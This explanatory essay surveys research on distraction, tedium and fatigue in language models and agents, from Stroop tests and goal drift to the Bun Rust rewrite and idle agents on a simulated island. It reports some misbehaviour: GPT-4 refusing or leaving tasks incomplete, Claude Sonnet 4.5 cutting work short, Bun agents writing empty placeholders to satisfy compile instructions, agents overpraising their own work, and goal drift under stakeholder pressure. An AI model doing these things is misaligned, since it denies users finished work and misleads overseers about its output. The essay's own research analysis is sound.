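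The main model tested was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which wrote out its reasoning before answering. It solved 95 per cent of the original problems but only 72.4 per cent of the altered ones. Each problem had many altered versions, and the model got every tested version right for only 6 of the 100 problems.

The model's accuracy was 63 per cent when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 81 per cent when it was off-topic, for example about someone's shoe size. The model also did worse when the added sentence mentioned a character from the problem. Both results would be expected if sentences that resemble relevant information draw the most attention, though Shi and colleagues didn't check what was happening inside the model.

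Some of this may not be distraction. School problems rarely contain useless facts, so a reader may reasonably assume that every sentence matters. When Shi and colleagues told the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, accuracy rose from 72.4 to 77.8 per cent. If that assumption were the only cause of the errors, the instruction should have helped more.

Having the model answer each question 20 times and taking the most common answer helped more, raising accuracy to 88 per cent. Many of the mistakes were therefore slips that the model didn't make every time. Even then, it got every version right for only 30 per cent of the problems.

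Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that the more recent models they tested remained highly accurate on these problems even when reasoning at length.

Text that seems irrelevant can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a small model completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". When the researchers put a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia before the prompt, the model's top answers changed to "Spanish" and related words. The added sentence didn't mention Argentina, but it showed what kind of answer was wanted. Unrelated sentences and random words usually made the correct answer slightly less likely, though one model was an exception.

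### When more reasoning makes it worse

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which usually makes them more accurate. Gema and colleagues designed tasks in which it makes them less accurate. A typical question begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2, but one to five irrelevant passages separate the beginning from the end, either statements about things like probabilities or pieces of computer code.

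With little or no reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 correctly answered nearly all the questions that contained irrelevant mathematics. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent on these questions and to about 80 per cent on those with irrelevant code. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the mathematics questions, perhaps partly because it wrote less. On the code questions, its accuracy rose when the researchers asked it to reason for longer.

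DeepSeek's R1 model had the largest drop in accuracy. With five irrelevant statements, it fell from about 70 per cent when the model's reasoning was shortest to 30 per cent when it was longest. But accuracy dropped only when the model chose how much to write, and the researchers ranked its five answers to each question by length. The model may have written more in some answers because it was already confused. The result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

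In their written reasoning, the models often started with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then went back to the details and got the question wrong. They seemed to be trying to use everything in the prompt. Gema and colleagues point out that this thoroughness may be desirable in other tasks. A bored clerk does nearly the opposite and overlooks the record in front of her.

Familiar wording can also mislead a model. When the irrelevant passages made the question resemble a famous paradox, o3 became more accurate as the researchers added more passages. Gema and colleagues suspect that o3 assumed a familiar puzzle had to be difficult, and that the extra passages made the puzzle harder to recognise.

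*Lost in the Noise* (2026) applied the same method of ranking answers by length to other tasks. Without distractors, answers with longer reasoning were less accurate on some tasks and more accurate on others. With the most damaging kind of distractor, they were less accurate on every task and for every model tested. The distractors also made the models write more. Because the study ranked answers by length, it's again unclear whether the extra reasoning caused the errors.

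### The word and the colour

In June 2026, the press reported that GPT-5 and other models fall back on automatic responses as a task gets longer. The reports were based on a study in *PNAS Nexus*. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) had posted an early version, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, in March 2025. They gave language models the Stroop test, which psychologists have used since the 1930s. The test shows the names of colours in ink of a different colour, such as the word "blue" in red, and asks for the colour of the ink. People find this hard because they read the word automatically.

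The models saw pictures containing one to forty words. According to the journal's press release, EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91 per cent of the colours correctly with five mismatched words, 57 per cent with ten and 15 per cent with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24 per cent with forty. In lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell almost to zero. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives lower figures for forty mismatched words, 1 per cent for GPT-4o and 10 per cent for Claude, which may come from those mixed lists.

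The models had trouble with the competing words, not simply with colours or long lists, and the trouble got much worse with more of them. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, their accuracy on long lists was excellent when the words matched their colours. Dolan adds that they were almost perfect at naming the colour of meaningless strings of Xs.

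This differs from losing concentration over time, because all the words were in one picture and a longer list only made that picture fuller. The detailed figures are also limited to models from 2024. The press release says GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results but doesn't give their scores.

Patel and colleagues blame the design of transformers, arguing that people can use a goal to suppress an automatic response, while a transformer can only give the response less weight. But Patel told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, which makes the limit sound less fundamental. He also said that models that write and run code tend to solve the task perfectly.

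Patel counts this as avoiding the test, just as a person could avoid it by blurring their vision until they can't read the words. That's fair if the aim is to study attention. But someone who only wants ten thousand dates checked will be happy for the model to write a program to do it.

*CogBattery* (2026), a larger comparison, used text instead of pictures. On its Stroop test, people's accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent when word and colour matched to 92.5 per cent when they didn't. The models' average fell from 92.6 to 55.5 per cent. On mismatched items, the models answered with the word itself 38 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people.

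Overall, the models' accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points more than people's did, but the gap was only about 9 points for models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

The models did better on another test of self-control, called go/no-go, in which the participant has to respond to one signal and hold back on another. People wrongly responded to the second signal 21 per cent of the time, while the nine largest models never did. The written version leaves out the time pressure and physical movement that make the test hard for people, so the result doesn't show that models have more self-control. It does show that a model can have trouble ignoring a word without having a general problem with holding back.

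*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) also used a written test modelled on the Stroop task. All 11 versions of small open models showed interference. The effect was weakest in a version with nine billion parameters and strongest in one with seven billion, so size alone doesn't explain the variation.

Models and people probably both make this mistake because they have had far more practice reading words than naming ink colours. Models are unlikely to have copied it from human writing, because people rarely write down their answers to a Stroop test. It is better explained as a mistake that any learner can make after practising one response much more than another.

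### Drifting away from a goal

An agent that works for a long time can also show goal drift, a gradual departure from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulated investment fund. Four models took turns managing the fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in.

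The researchers then put pressure on the agents to pursue the other goal. They sent emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news about the success of rival funds, along with technical questions on unrelated subjects. They measured drift as

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − share with pressure

An agent that invests 80 per cent of its budget in suitable companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2. The maximum score is 1.

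When the instructions simply told the agents to maximise profits, their scores were between 0.51 and 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most. But the drift almost disappeared when the instructions told the agents to treat maximising profits as their only goal and completely ignore emissions.

It's debatable whether the original drift was distraction, because distraction requires irrelevant input and the agents may have had good reason to treat the emails as relevant. A human fund manager might well change course after enough complaints from people with a stake in the fund, and we wouldn't call her distracted. The emails also worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers deliberately train into models.

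Another experiment avoids some of this difficulty. The agents' main goal was to reduce emissions, but they first had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens. Its only lapse was that it sometimes failed to sell some of its old shares in the hardest conditions.

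To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the rounds of profit-making with an equally long stretch of one repeated token. The agents drifted much less, so length alone was not the main cause. In another version, the researchers kept the messages sent to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, as though the agents were continuing a pattern instead of following their instructions. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

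People do something similar when they set out for the shops on a Saturday and find themselves driving to the office, even though they don't want to go to work. McCarthy worried that a machine might come to want a subgoal for its own sake. An agent that keeps buying profitable shares could be an example, or it could just be repeating what it did before. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini about its goal at the end, it usually gave one that didn't match its original instructions. That doesn't show which explanation is right, because an agent that copies its past actions may also describe its goal to fit them.

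Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for the best model they tested. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent models in a similar simulation and found that most of them kept to their goal under pressure. However, they often drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. For example, if the weaker agent had been skipping records, the one that took over halfway through might go on skipping them.

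### The Yellowstone photographs

The best-known story of a distracted AI is from October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. In its account of developing this ability, Anthropic described some amusing incidents from recording demonstrations. Once, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. Another time, it "took a break" from a coding demonstration and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

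People liked this story because so many of them have done the same at work. But "took a break" is Anthropic's description of what Claude did, and it doesn't explain why Claude did it. Claude might have clicked on the wrong thing, as it apparently did when it stopped the recording. A link or picture on the screen might have led it to the photographs, which would make this a case of distraction. Or it might have misunderstood what it was supposed to do next.

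To show that Claude was bored, someone would have to compare many runs of repetitive work with many runs of varied work. Anthropic reported one incident because it was funny, and demonstrations in which Claude keeps coding go unreported.

### How long can a model keep going?

A seriously distractible agent should have trouble finishing long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview,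 with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

A rough calculation shows why this is relevant. Suppose a model has the same chance of going irretrievably wrong in each hour's worth of human work. To complete half of all 16-hour tasks, it must get through each hour with a probability of

0.5^(1/16) ≈ 0.96

So its chance of failing for good in any given hour can be only about 4 per cent. This includes failures of every kind, such as programming mistakes and gaps in its knowledge, so distraction can account for only part of it. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would complete an hour's work about 7 times in a million.

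The newer model's 16-hour horizon measures how much work it can do, and concentration is only one of the things that affect this. A model can often do in minutes what takes a person all day, and some tasks take people a long time because they have to look up things the model already knows. The model may also get distracted and recover without affecting its result. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined technical problems with few distractions, such as irrelevant emails.

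The figures are also least reliable for the best models. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the true horizon for Claude Mythos Preview could be well above that. In June 2026 METR published an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't consider it robust.

Still, the increase from minutes to hours is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models inevitably lose track of a task as it gets longer. Most of the models that did badly in the distraction experiments are also much older than Claude Mythos Preview. But we can't tell from its time horizon how it would do on the Stroop test, or whether five irrelevant statements would stop it from correctly counting an apple and an orange.

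### What people and models have in common

People and language models both judge relevance by clues that can mislead them. Shi and colleagues mention psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems. A model is more likely to go wrong if the irrelevant sentence is about the same topic as the problem, and a person might also have to read such a sentence twice.

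Other causes of human distraction have no obvious counterpart in these experiments. The clerk may look up because a door slams or because she slept badly, or she may start thinking about dinner when nothing around her relates to food. In most of the experiments, researchers put the distracting text into the model's prompt. But a reasoning model can add distracting text of its own, because what it writes while working on a problem becomes part of the text it processes.

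By the afternoon, the clerk may have forgotten the conversation in the corridor, but an irrelevant passage can keep affecting a model for as long as it stays in the context window. Deleting the passage removes it completely. When models get distracted, it isn't because they have forgotten the rest of the text. In *CogBattery*, models recalled an average of 13.5 words from a list of 16 on the first attempt, while people recalled 7.2, though the models could still consult the list and people couldn't.

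People usually take longer over the Stroop test when the word and the colour conflict, which helps them get the answer right. A language model that answers immediately does about the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the choice is. It can't slow down without writing something first. This may partly explain why conflict mainly slows people down but makes models less accurate. Extra reasoning doesn't always solve the problem, as Claude Opus 4's trouble with the fruit shows.

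The clerk is also easier to distract when she is bored. Nobody has shown that this is true of language models, and these experiments couldn't show it because none compared a dull task with an interesting one that was otherwise the same.

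## Do language models tire of dull work?

To find out whether tedium affects a language model, researchers have to vary how tedious the work is. Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026) came close to this in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a study published on Substack. They gave agents either easy or grinding work, then asked for their political opinions.

### The overworked agents

The prompt told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. In half the sessions, the manager quickly accepted the summary and gave clear, specific comments. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds, saying only that it "still isn't fully meeting the rubric".

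The researchers also varied the manager, the pay and the stakes. The manager was either respectful or curt. After the task, the agent learned either that all four workers had earned the same or that their pay differed because of performance, a coin flip, or a rule that gave more to a system operated by a human. Half the agents were also warned that low performers might be "shut down and replaced". The full design had 32 combinations. The team ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, an average of 115 per combination.

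Each agent then rated political statements from 1 to 7. After the grinding work, the models were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, and the biggest change was in their support for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more critical of inequality and more favourable to redistribution, labour unions and the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces, in which "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words most typical of agents that had done the grinding work.

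The shifts were only about 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or between 0.1 and 0.3 of a point. They look larger when expressed as Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size:

d = difference between the two averages / standard deviation of the answers

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, d was −0.6, the largest effect among the three models and medium to large by the usual convention. A small shift can produce a large d when the answers hardly vary. If Claude's average moved by 0.3 of a point, for example, the standard deviation was only 0.5. People would probably disagree much more about radical restructuring, so the same shift among them would give a smaller d.

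The work itself mattered most. The manager's tone and the pay made no big difference, and the researchers report no separate effect for the threat of replacement. But the grinding work was unfair as well as repetitive, and a person whose boss kept rejecting good summaries without explanation might get angry long before she got bored. The rejections also made the session longer. A better test of boredom would have the manager accept every summary and vary only how monotonous the documents are.

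### The script of the aggrieved worker

Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thinks the agents changed persona. In Gilson's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (2026), he points out that models have learned from Reddit discussions in which people complain about late-stage capitalism. Thankless work may make an agent talk like a typical Reddit user who is sceptical of American capitalism.

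A commenter on the Substack post thought this undermined the talk of changing preferences. The commenter argued that people's class consciousness depends on their material interests, their bodies and their need to earn a living, none of which the models have. In the commenter's view, the grinding condition merely resembled a familiar story about a frustrated worker with a bad manager, and the models continued the story. Another reader suspected that models would recognise the set-up as an experiment, which could make them express more or less Marxist views. Imas and colleagues found clear signs in some of the agents' writing that the agents knew they were being studied.

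The prompts include a "Worker C", a manager and a threat of replacement, all of which encourage a model to play a frustrated worker. But these details can't explain the difference by themselves, because agents with the easy job got them too. And if the models were playing an aggrieved worker at any sign of a bad workplace, a curt manager or pay decided by a coin flip should also have changed their answers. The pay may have had little effect because the agents heard about it only after the task, but they encountered the manager's tone while they worked.

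To test whether the models were continuing a familiar story about an aggrieved worker, researchers could leave the manager, colleagues and pay out of the prompt and have software reject the summary six times with the same uninformative error message. If the models' politics still changed, that story would be a less convincing explanation.

### Notes to the next worker

The sessions involved no training, so the agents' networks stayed the same. The change in their answers depended on the text in their context windows. Imas and colleagues point out that starting a new window restores the original attitudes.

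Many agents, however, write notes for later agents. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves that would be "working in a different setting". New agents then read these notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, the new agents that read notes from the grinding condition expressed more radical views, even though their own manager had treated their work fairly.

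The notes rarely mentioned politics, but they nearly always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro told the next agent to "remember the feeling of having no voice". It also advised the agent to look for a way to raise complaints, and to do the task as instructed if there was none.

A simple mechanism may explain why the first agent seemed to pass a grudge to the second. The first agent's context window contained six rounds of rejection, and the second agent's contained a description of them. Either text could suggest the same character. The request also encouraged this kind of note, because an agent writing for someone in a different setting has little reason to pass on tips about summarising. Operators might prevent the effect by asking only for such tips or by deleting the note. Imas and colleagues call the follow-up preliminary and worry that few operators will read what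 their agents write to each other.

### Does the work get worse?

An agent that complains about its work does not necessarily do it badly. In Gilson's interview, Hall says his team has yet to find out whether the changed attitudes affect what agents do, for example whether an agent that summarises the news would start to do so differently.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models do repetitive work, without asking them how they felt about it. The models received a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge and only had to keep repeating these steps.

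Even a worker that never tires is more likely to have made a mistake after more steps. If it gets 99 per cent of steps right, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after about 69 steps. So finding a mistake in most long runs doesn't show that the worker is getting worse. To test whether a model gets worse during a run, Sinha and colleagues checked whether each new addition was correct given the total the model had just stated, even if that total was wrong.

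All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. The best of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models' accuracy on individual additions also fell as the task went on, which wouldn't happen if their error rate were constant.

The model probably became less accurate either just because the text was getting longer or because the model was reacting to its own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling how many were wrong, and then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

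Even when all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, remained nearly perfect. But when Sinha and colleagues put errors into the history, accuracy fell even in the largest models, and it fell further with more errors. They call this self-conditioning. They explain that a model learns in pretraining to produce a likely continuation of its text, and a list full of wrong answers is likely to continue with more of them.

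An invented example shows how this could build up. Suppose a model checks 10,000 records, and its chance of getting the next one wrong is

0.01 + 0.5 × share of earlier records it got wrong

The second term raises the average number of records the model would get wrong from about 100 to about 199. The early records matter a great deal, because a model that got the first one wrong would have a 51 per cent chance of getting the second wrong, while a model that got the first 50 right would have only a 1 per cent chance of error on the next. Two identical copies could therefore finish with very different results. If someone removed each answer from the context window before the next record, the chance of error would stay at 1 per cent.

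Sinha and colleagues contrast their result with people, who usually get better at a task with practice. The contrast is only partly fair, since Mackworth's observers missed more signals as their watch went on. But a half-hour break helped those observers, whereas a model that waits all night and then continues from the same text is as likely to err as before. Correcting the model's earlier answers would help immediately. Mackworth's observers declined even though they had no list of their own mistakes in front of them.

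Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but this works only when the model doesn't need the older ones. Telling models to check their previous total first worked less well. It helped Google's Gemma 3 models early on, but the extra checking filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

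The most effective remedy was to use models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer. At turn 100, the Qwen3 reasoning models were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had little effect. Training that rewards correct results may also weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the text.

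Reasoning also let models do many more additions in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models tested couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions at 80 per cent accuracy or better, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

Adding numbers is much simpler than most real jobs, so Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three more realistic tests of agents. They judged that between 20 and 48 per cent of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. In one run, an agent shopping online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The judgement is subjective, and an agent may repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one, but neither explanation requires the agent to be bored.

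### Lazy in December

Users have long accused language models of laziness. In November and December 2023, developers complained that GPT-4 was refusing tasks or writing incomplete code. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints in a post from its ChatGPT account. It said that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November, that the behaviour "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix.

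Some users proposed a "winter break hypothesis", that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, found that GPT-4 Turbo's answers were 5 per cent shorter when the prompt said it was December than when it said May. But CIO Dive, a trade news site, reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result, and nobody proved the hypothesis.

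Even if the effect were real, it wouldn't show that the model was tired. A date in the prompt could make it imitate people who are about to go on holiday, before it had done any work. And an answer that is 5 per cent shorter isn't necessarily worse.

CIO Dive also gives a less human explanation from James Zou, who worked on research from Stanford and Berkeley that found unintended changes in the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 earlier that year. Changing a model to improve one kind of answer can make other kinds worse. OpenAI's statement that it had made no changes since 11 November doesn't rule this out, because the complaints began in November. OpenAI also released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo that month, so some users were probably comparing two different models.

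In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of the preview, which it said was meant to reduce "laziness", or cases where the model doesn't complete a task. The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't explain what it had fixed, so the cause remains uncertain. The following month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). The complaints were mainly about models that left ordinary requests unfinished, not about models that started well and did worse after hours of work.

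### Running out of room

In a better-understood case, an agent did cut its work short towards the end. In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt Devin, its software engineering agent, to use Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even if there was plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

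The agent worked properly for a while and then hurried to finish, which could easily be mistaken for fatigue. Cognition stopped the hurrying by switching on a version of the model with a context window of a million tokens and letting it use only 200,000. The model behaved normally once its nominal window was far larger than it needed.

This trick changed how much room the model appeared to have but left the work the same. If the model had been reacting to how much it had already done, or to how dull the work was, a larger window shouldn't have helped. The result is what one would expect if the model was trying to finish before it ran out of space, though Cognition was reporting on its own product and gave no figures for this comparison.

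Finishing early can be sensible, because an agent that runs out of context before handing in its work may get no credit for it. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach a model to do this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also ran fewer tools at once as its context window filled, which led Cognition to suspect that training had taught it to keep track of its context. If so, the problem was that the model kept underestimating how many tokens it had left.

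Anthropic later confirmed the behaviour. Its engineers found that summarising the earlier conversation so that the same agent could continue didn't fully solve the problem, so they cleared the context window and gave a fresh agent a written account of the remaining work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when they tried the same system with Claude Opus 4.5, released soon after the earlier model, the behaviour that had looked like weariness was gone and the resets were no longer useful.

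Cognition has since become much more confident about long jobs. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research says that Claude Fable 5 is the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. This is a customer's opinion in an article promoting the model, so it is weak evidence of how well the model performs.

### What models say they prefer

A model could dislike dull work without doing it badly. Sofroniew and colleagues, for instance, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked boring work low when it chose between descriptions of activities. Developers have also begun to study such preferences out of concern for the models themselves. The model welfare section of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, released with the model in 2025, covers the model's task preferences and a search for expressions that might bear on its welfare.

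A preference stated in advance isn't evidence of fatigue. Someone who hates ironing may hate the first shirt as much as the twentieth, and iron both equally well. To find out whether a model's reluctance grows, researchers could let it switch to another job at different points. Suppose it switches 20 per cent of the time after processing ten records and 60 per cent after four thousand. If it still switches only 20 per cent of the time after an equally long run of varied work, monotony probably contributed to the increase. If the rate is still 20 per cent after four thousand records, the model may dislike the records without tiring of them.

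Such a test relies on what the model does because what it says about itself may be unreliable. Cognition found, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "very precise" but consistently wrong estimates of how much context it had left. A model could also be wrong about whether it is bored, and nobody has an equivalent of the token count to check that against.

Models also overrate their own work. Anthropic found that agents tended to praise what they had made even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Training a separate agent to be critical was easier than getting the original agent to criticize its own work. If an agent reports after a long task that its work is still excellent, someone should check its most recent records.

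In the overwork experiment, the agents' answers changed with what had happened in the session, as they would if the agents were honestly reporting weariness or only playing a weary character. The reports would be more convincing if they predicted something that playing the character doesn't require, such as how many errors the agent is about to make. They would be more convincing still if researchers could change an internal representation of boredom without changing the text, and the reports changed with it.

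We can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a model isn't bored because it doesn't complain about dull work. Post-training can teach a model to hide its boredom as easily as to lose it, so silence alone is weak evidence.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Language models can now do a large amount of dull work, regardless of their self-reports about it. Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it in 11 days into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

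Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Claude Fable 5. He directed about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at a time. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another fixed them. The project used 690 million output tokens and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices.

Much of this work was monotonous. There were 1,448 files to translate as literally as possible, and at one point about 16,000 errors kept the code from being compiled into a program a computer could run. The finished version passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms, and Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any of them. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so the new version appears to be in everyday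 use.

The agents did take shortcuts when Sumner told them to get the code to compile. They replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. A bored programmer might do the same, but two details suggest another cause: the placeholders satisfied the literal instruction, and the agents started using them early in the project. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the shortcuts stopped within a few hours.

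Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one kind of check runs in every version of a Zig program, while its Rust counterpart is left out of the version that users get. Claude had translated a check that also updated a list, so the released version stopped updating the list. A rested programmer could make this mistake about Rust at the start of the job.

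Another fault looks more like carelessness. An agent used 64 as a temporary value and noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the proper one. No agent replaced it, so the program could store about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million. The agent that wrote the comment may have finished its part of the job, and the next agent to work on the file may not have treated the comment as an instruction. A tired person, by contrast, might have forgotten to come back to it.

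The project is strong evidence that dull work needn't wear out a system built from language models. It is much weaker evidence about a single model, because no copy of Claude had to do the whole job. The Zig files averaged about 370 lines, and Sumner gave the reviewers their own context windows, which contained the changes but not the reasoning behind them. A mistake in one file was therefore unlikely to lead to mistakes in the next, whereas in Sinha and colleagues' additions, earlier mistakes did lead to later ones. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days monitoring the results and rewriting the instructions when something went wrong.

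He doesn't report whether individual agents made more mistakes as their context windows filled. To find out, someone would have to give one agent hundreds of files in a single session, give the same files to fresh agents in a different order, and compare the errors file by file.

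## What do AI agents do when they are given nothing to do?

The agents that translated Bun always had another file or error to deal with. An agent with no assigned work can stop what it is doing at any time, so anything like boredom might be easier to see. In October 2026, researchers at MIT described what happened when they left such agents alone on a simulated island.

### Thirty hours on an island

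Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, ran thirteen copies of an agent called Eko, each on its own island for thirty hours. Eko was Claude Opus 4.7 working through Claude Code. The island had raised platforms, the tallest of which was called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. It received a text listing of where everything was, but no pictures.

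Each session opened with the single word "Begin". Every hour, the researchers cleared the agent's context window and reset the island. Only the agent's own files were kept, including a diary of events and a file of knowledge and techniques, which it read at the start of the next session.

One agent failed to reach the Spire in its first hour. It then carried the rock up to a neighbouring platform, stacked two blocks on top and jumped across. An hour later it found that throwing the rock hard produced extra cubes, and it used 31 cubes to spell its name. It threw the ring too far, lost it in the ocean and built a heart in memory of the ring. When the next reset brought the ring back, the agent used it as a basketball hoop. From the fifteenth hour it mostly laid out patterns on the ground, a new one every hour, including a sundial, a hexagram and several constellations.

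The other runs were quite different, although all thirteen started identically. Eight agents reached the Spire, the last in its thirtieth hour. Four built towers at least ten blocks high. Another never climbed onto a platform and drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions.

Some agents also spent time doing nothing. Whenever an agent ended its turn, a program asked it to continue, and sometimes the agent replied with just a full stop and took no action. The researchers labelled these pauses "resting" because the agents often described them as deliberate breaks. After building a spiral galaxy, for example, one agent wrote that it was "Resting on the edge of my galaxy" and answered the next few prompts with full stops. These pauses may not be a sign of tiredness, since a full stop is also about the shortest reply a model can give when it has to reply and has nothing to add.

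### Is it play?

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, taken from research on animals, children and games. One is making up unnecessary rules. For example, an agent surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Another is repeating an activity with variations. In one case, a game of throw and catch grew into juggling over many hours. The agents also seemed to engage in make-believe. One arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at four in the afternoon, stood at the four o'clock position as the hour hand.

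The last sign is doing something for its own sake. One agent checked its record of fifty juggling cycles, found that the catches had happened too fast to be real, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The researchers could identify nothing it gained by this. But a program kept asking the agents to carry on, so it's hard to tell whether the agent chose the activity for its own sake or to satisfy that request.

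Language models also did much of the observing. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the agents' activities into categories, and a newer Claude model scored the signs of play. Agents built on Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on each sign as agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The scoring model was told to score what the agents did in the world and to use their words only to interpret those actions. Even so, make-believe is easier to spot when an agent describes it, for example by saying that the ring is now a wishing well.

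Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but wanted more evidence about the cognitive functions behind the behaviour. According to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, she told MIT Technology Review that the models might be playing but that the paper doesn't establish that they are.

Cloos thinks the resemblance is more than superficial. In ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, a Czech television report, he argues that the agents' activities made them more competent at new tasks, as play does for children and animals. The researchers tested this by giving each agent one hour to pursue an assigned goal, and comparing the thirteen experienced agents with thirteen that had never seen the island:

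| Goal | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build one tall tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

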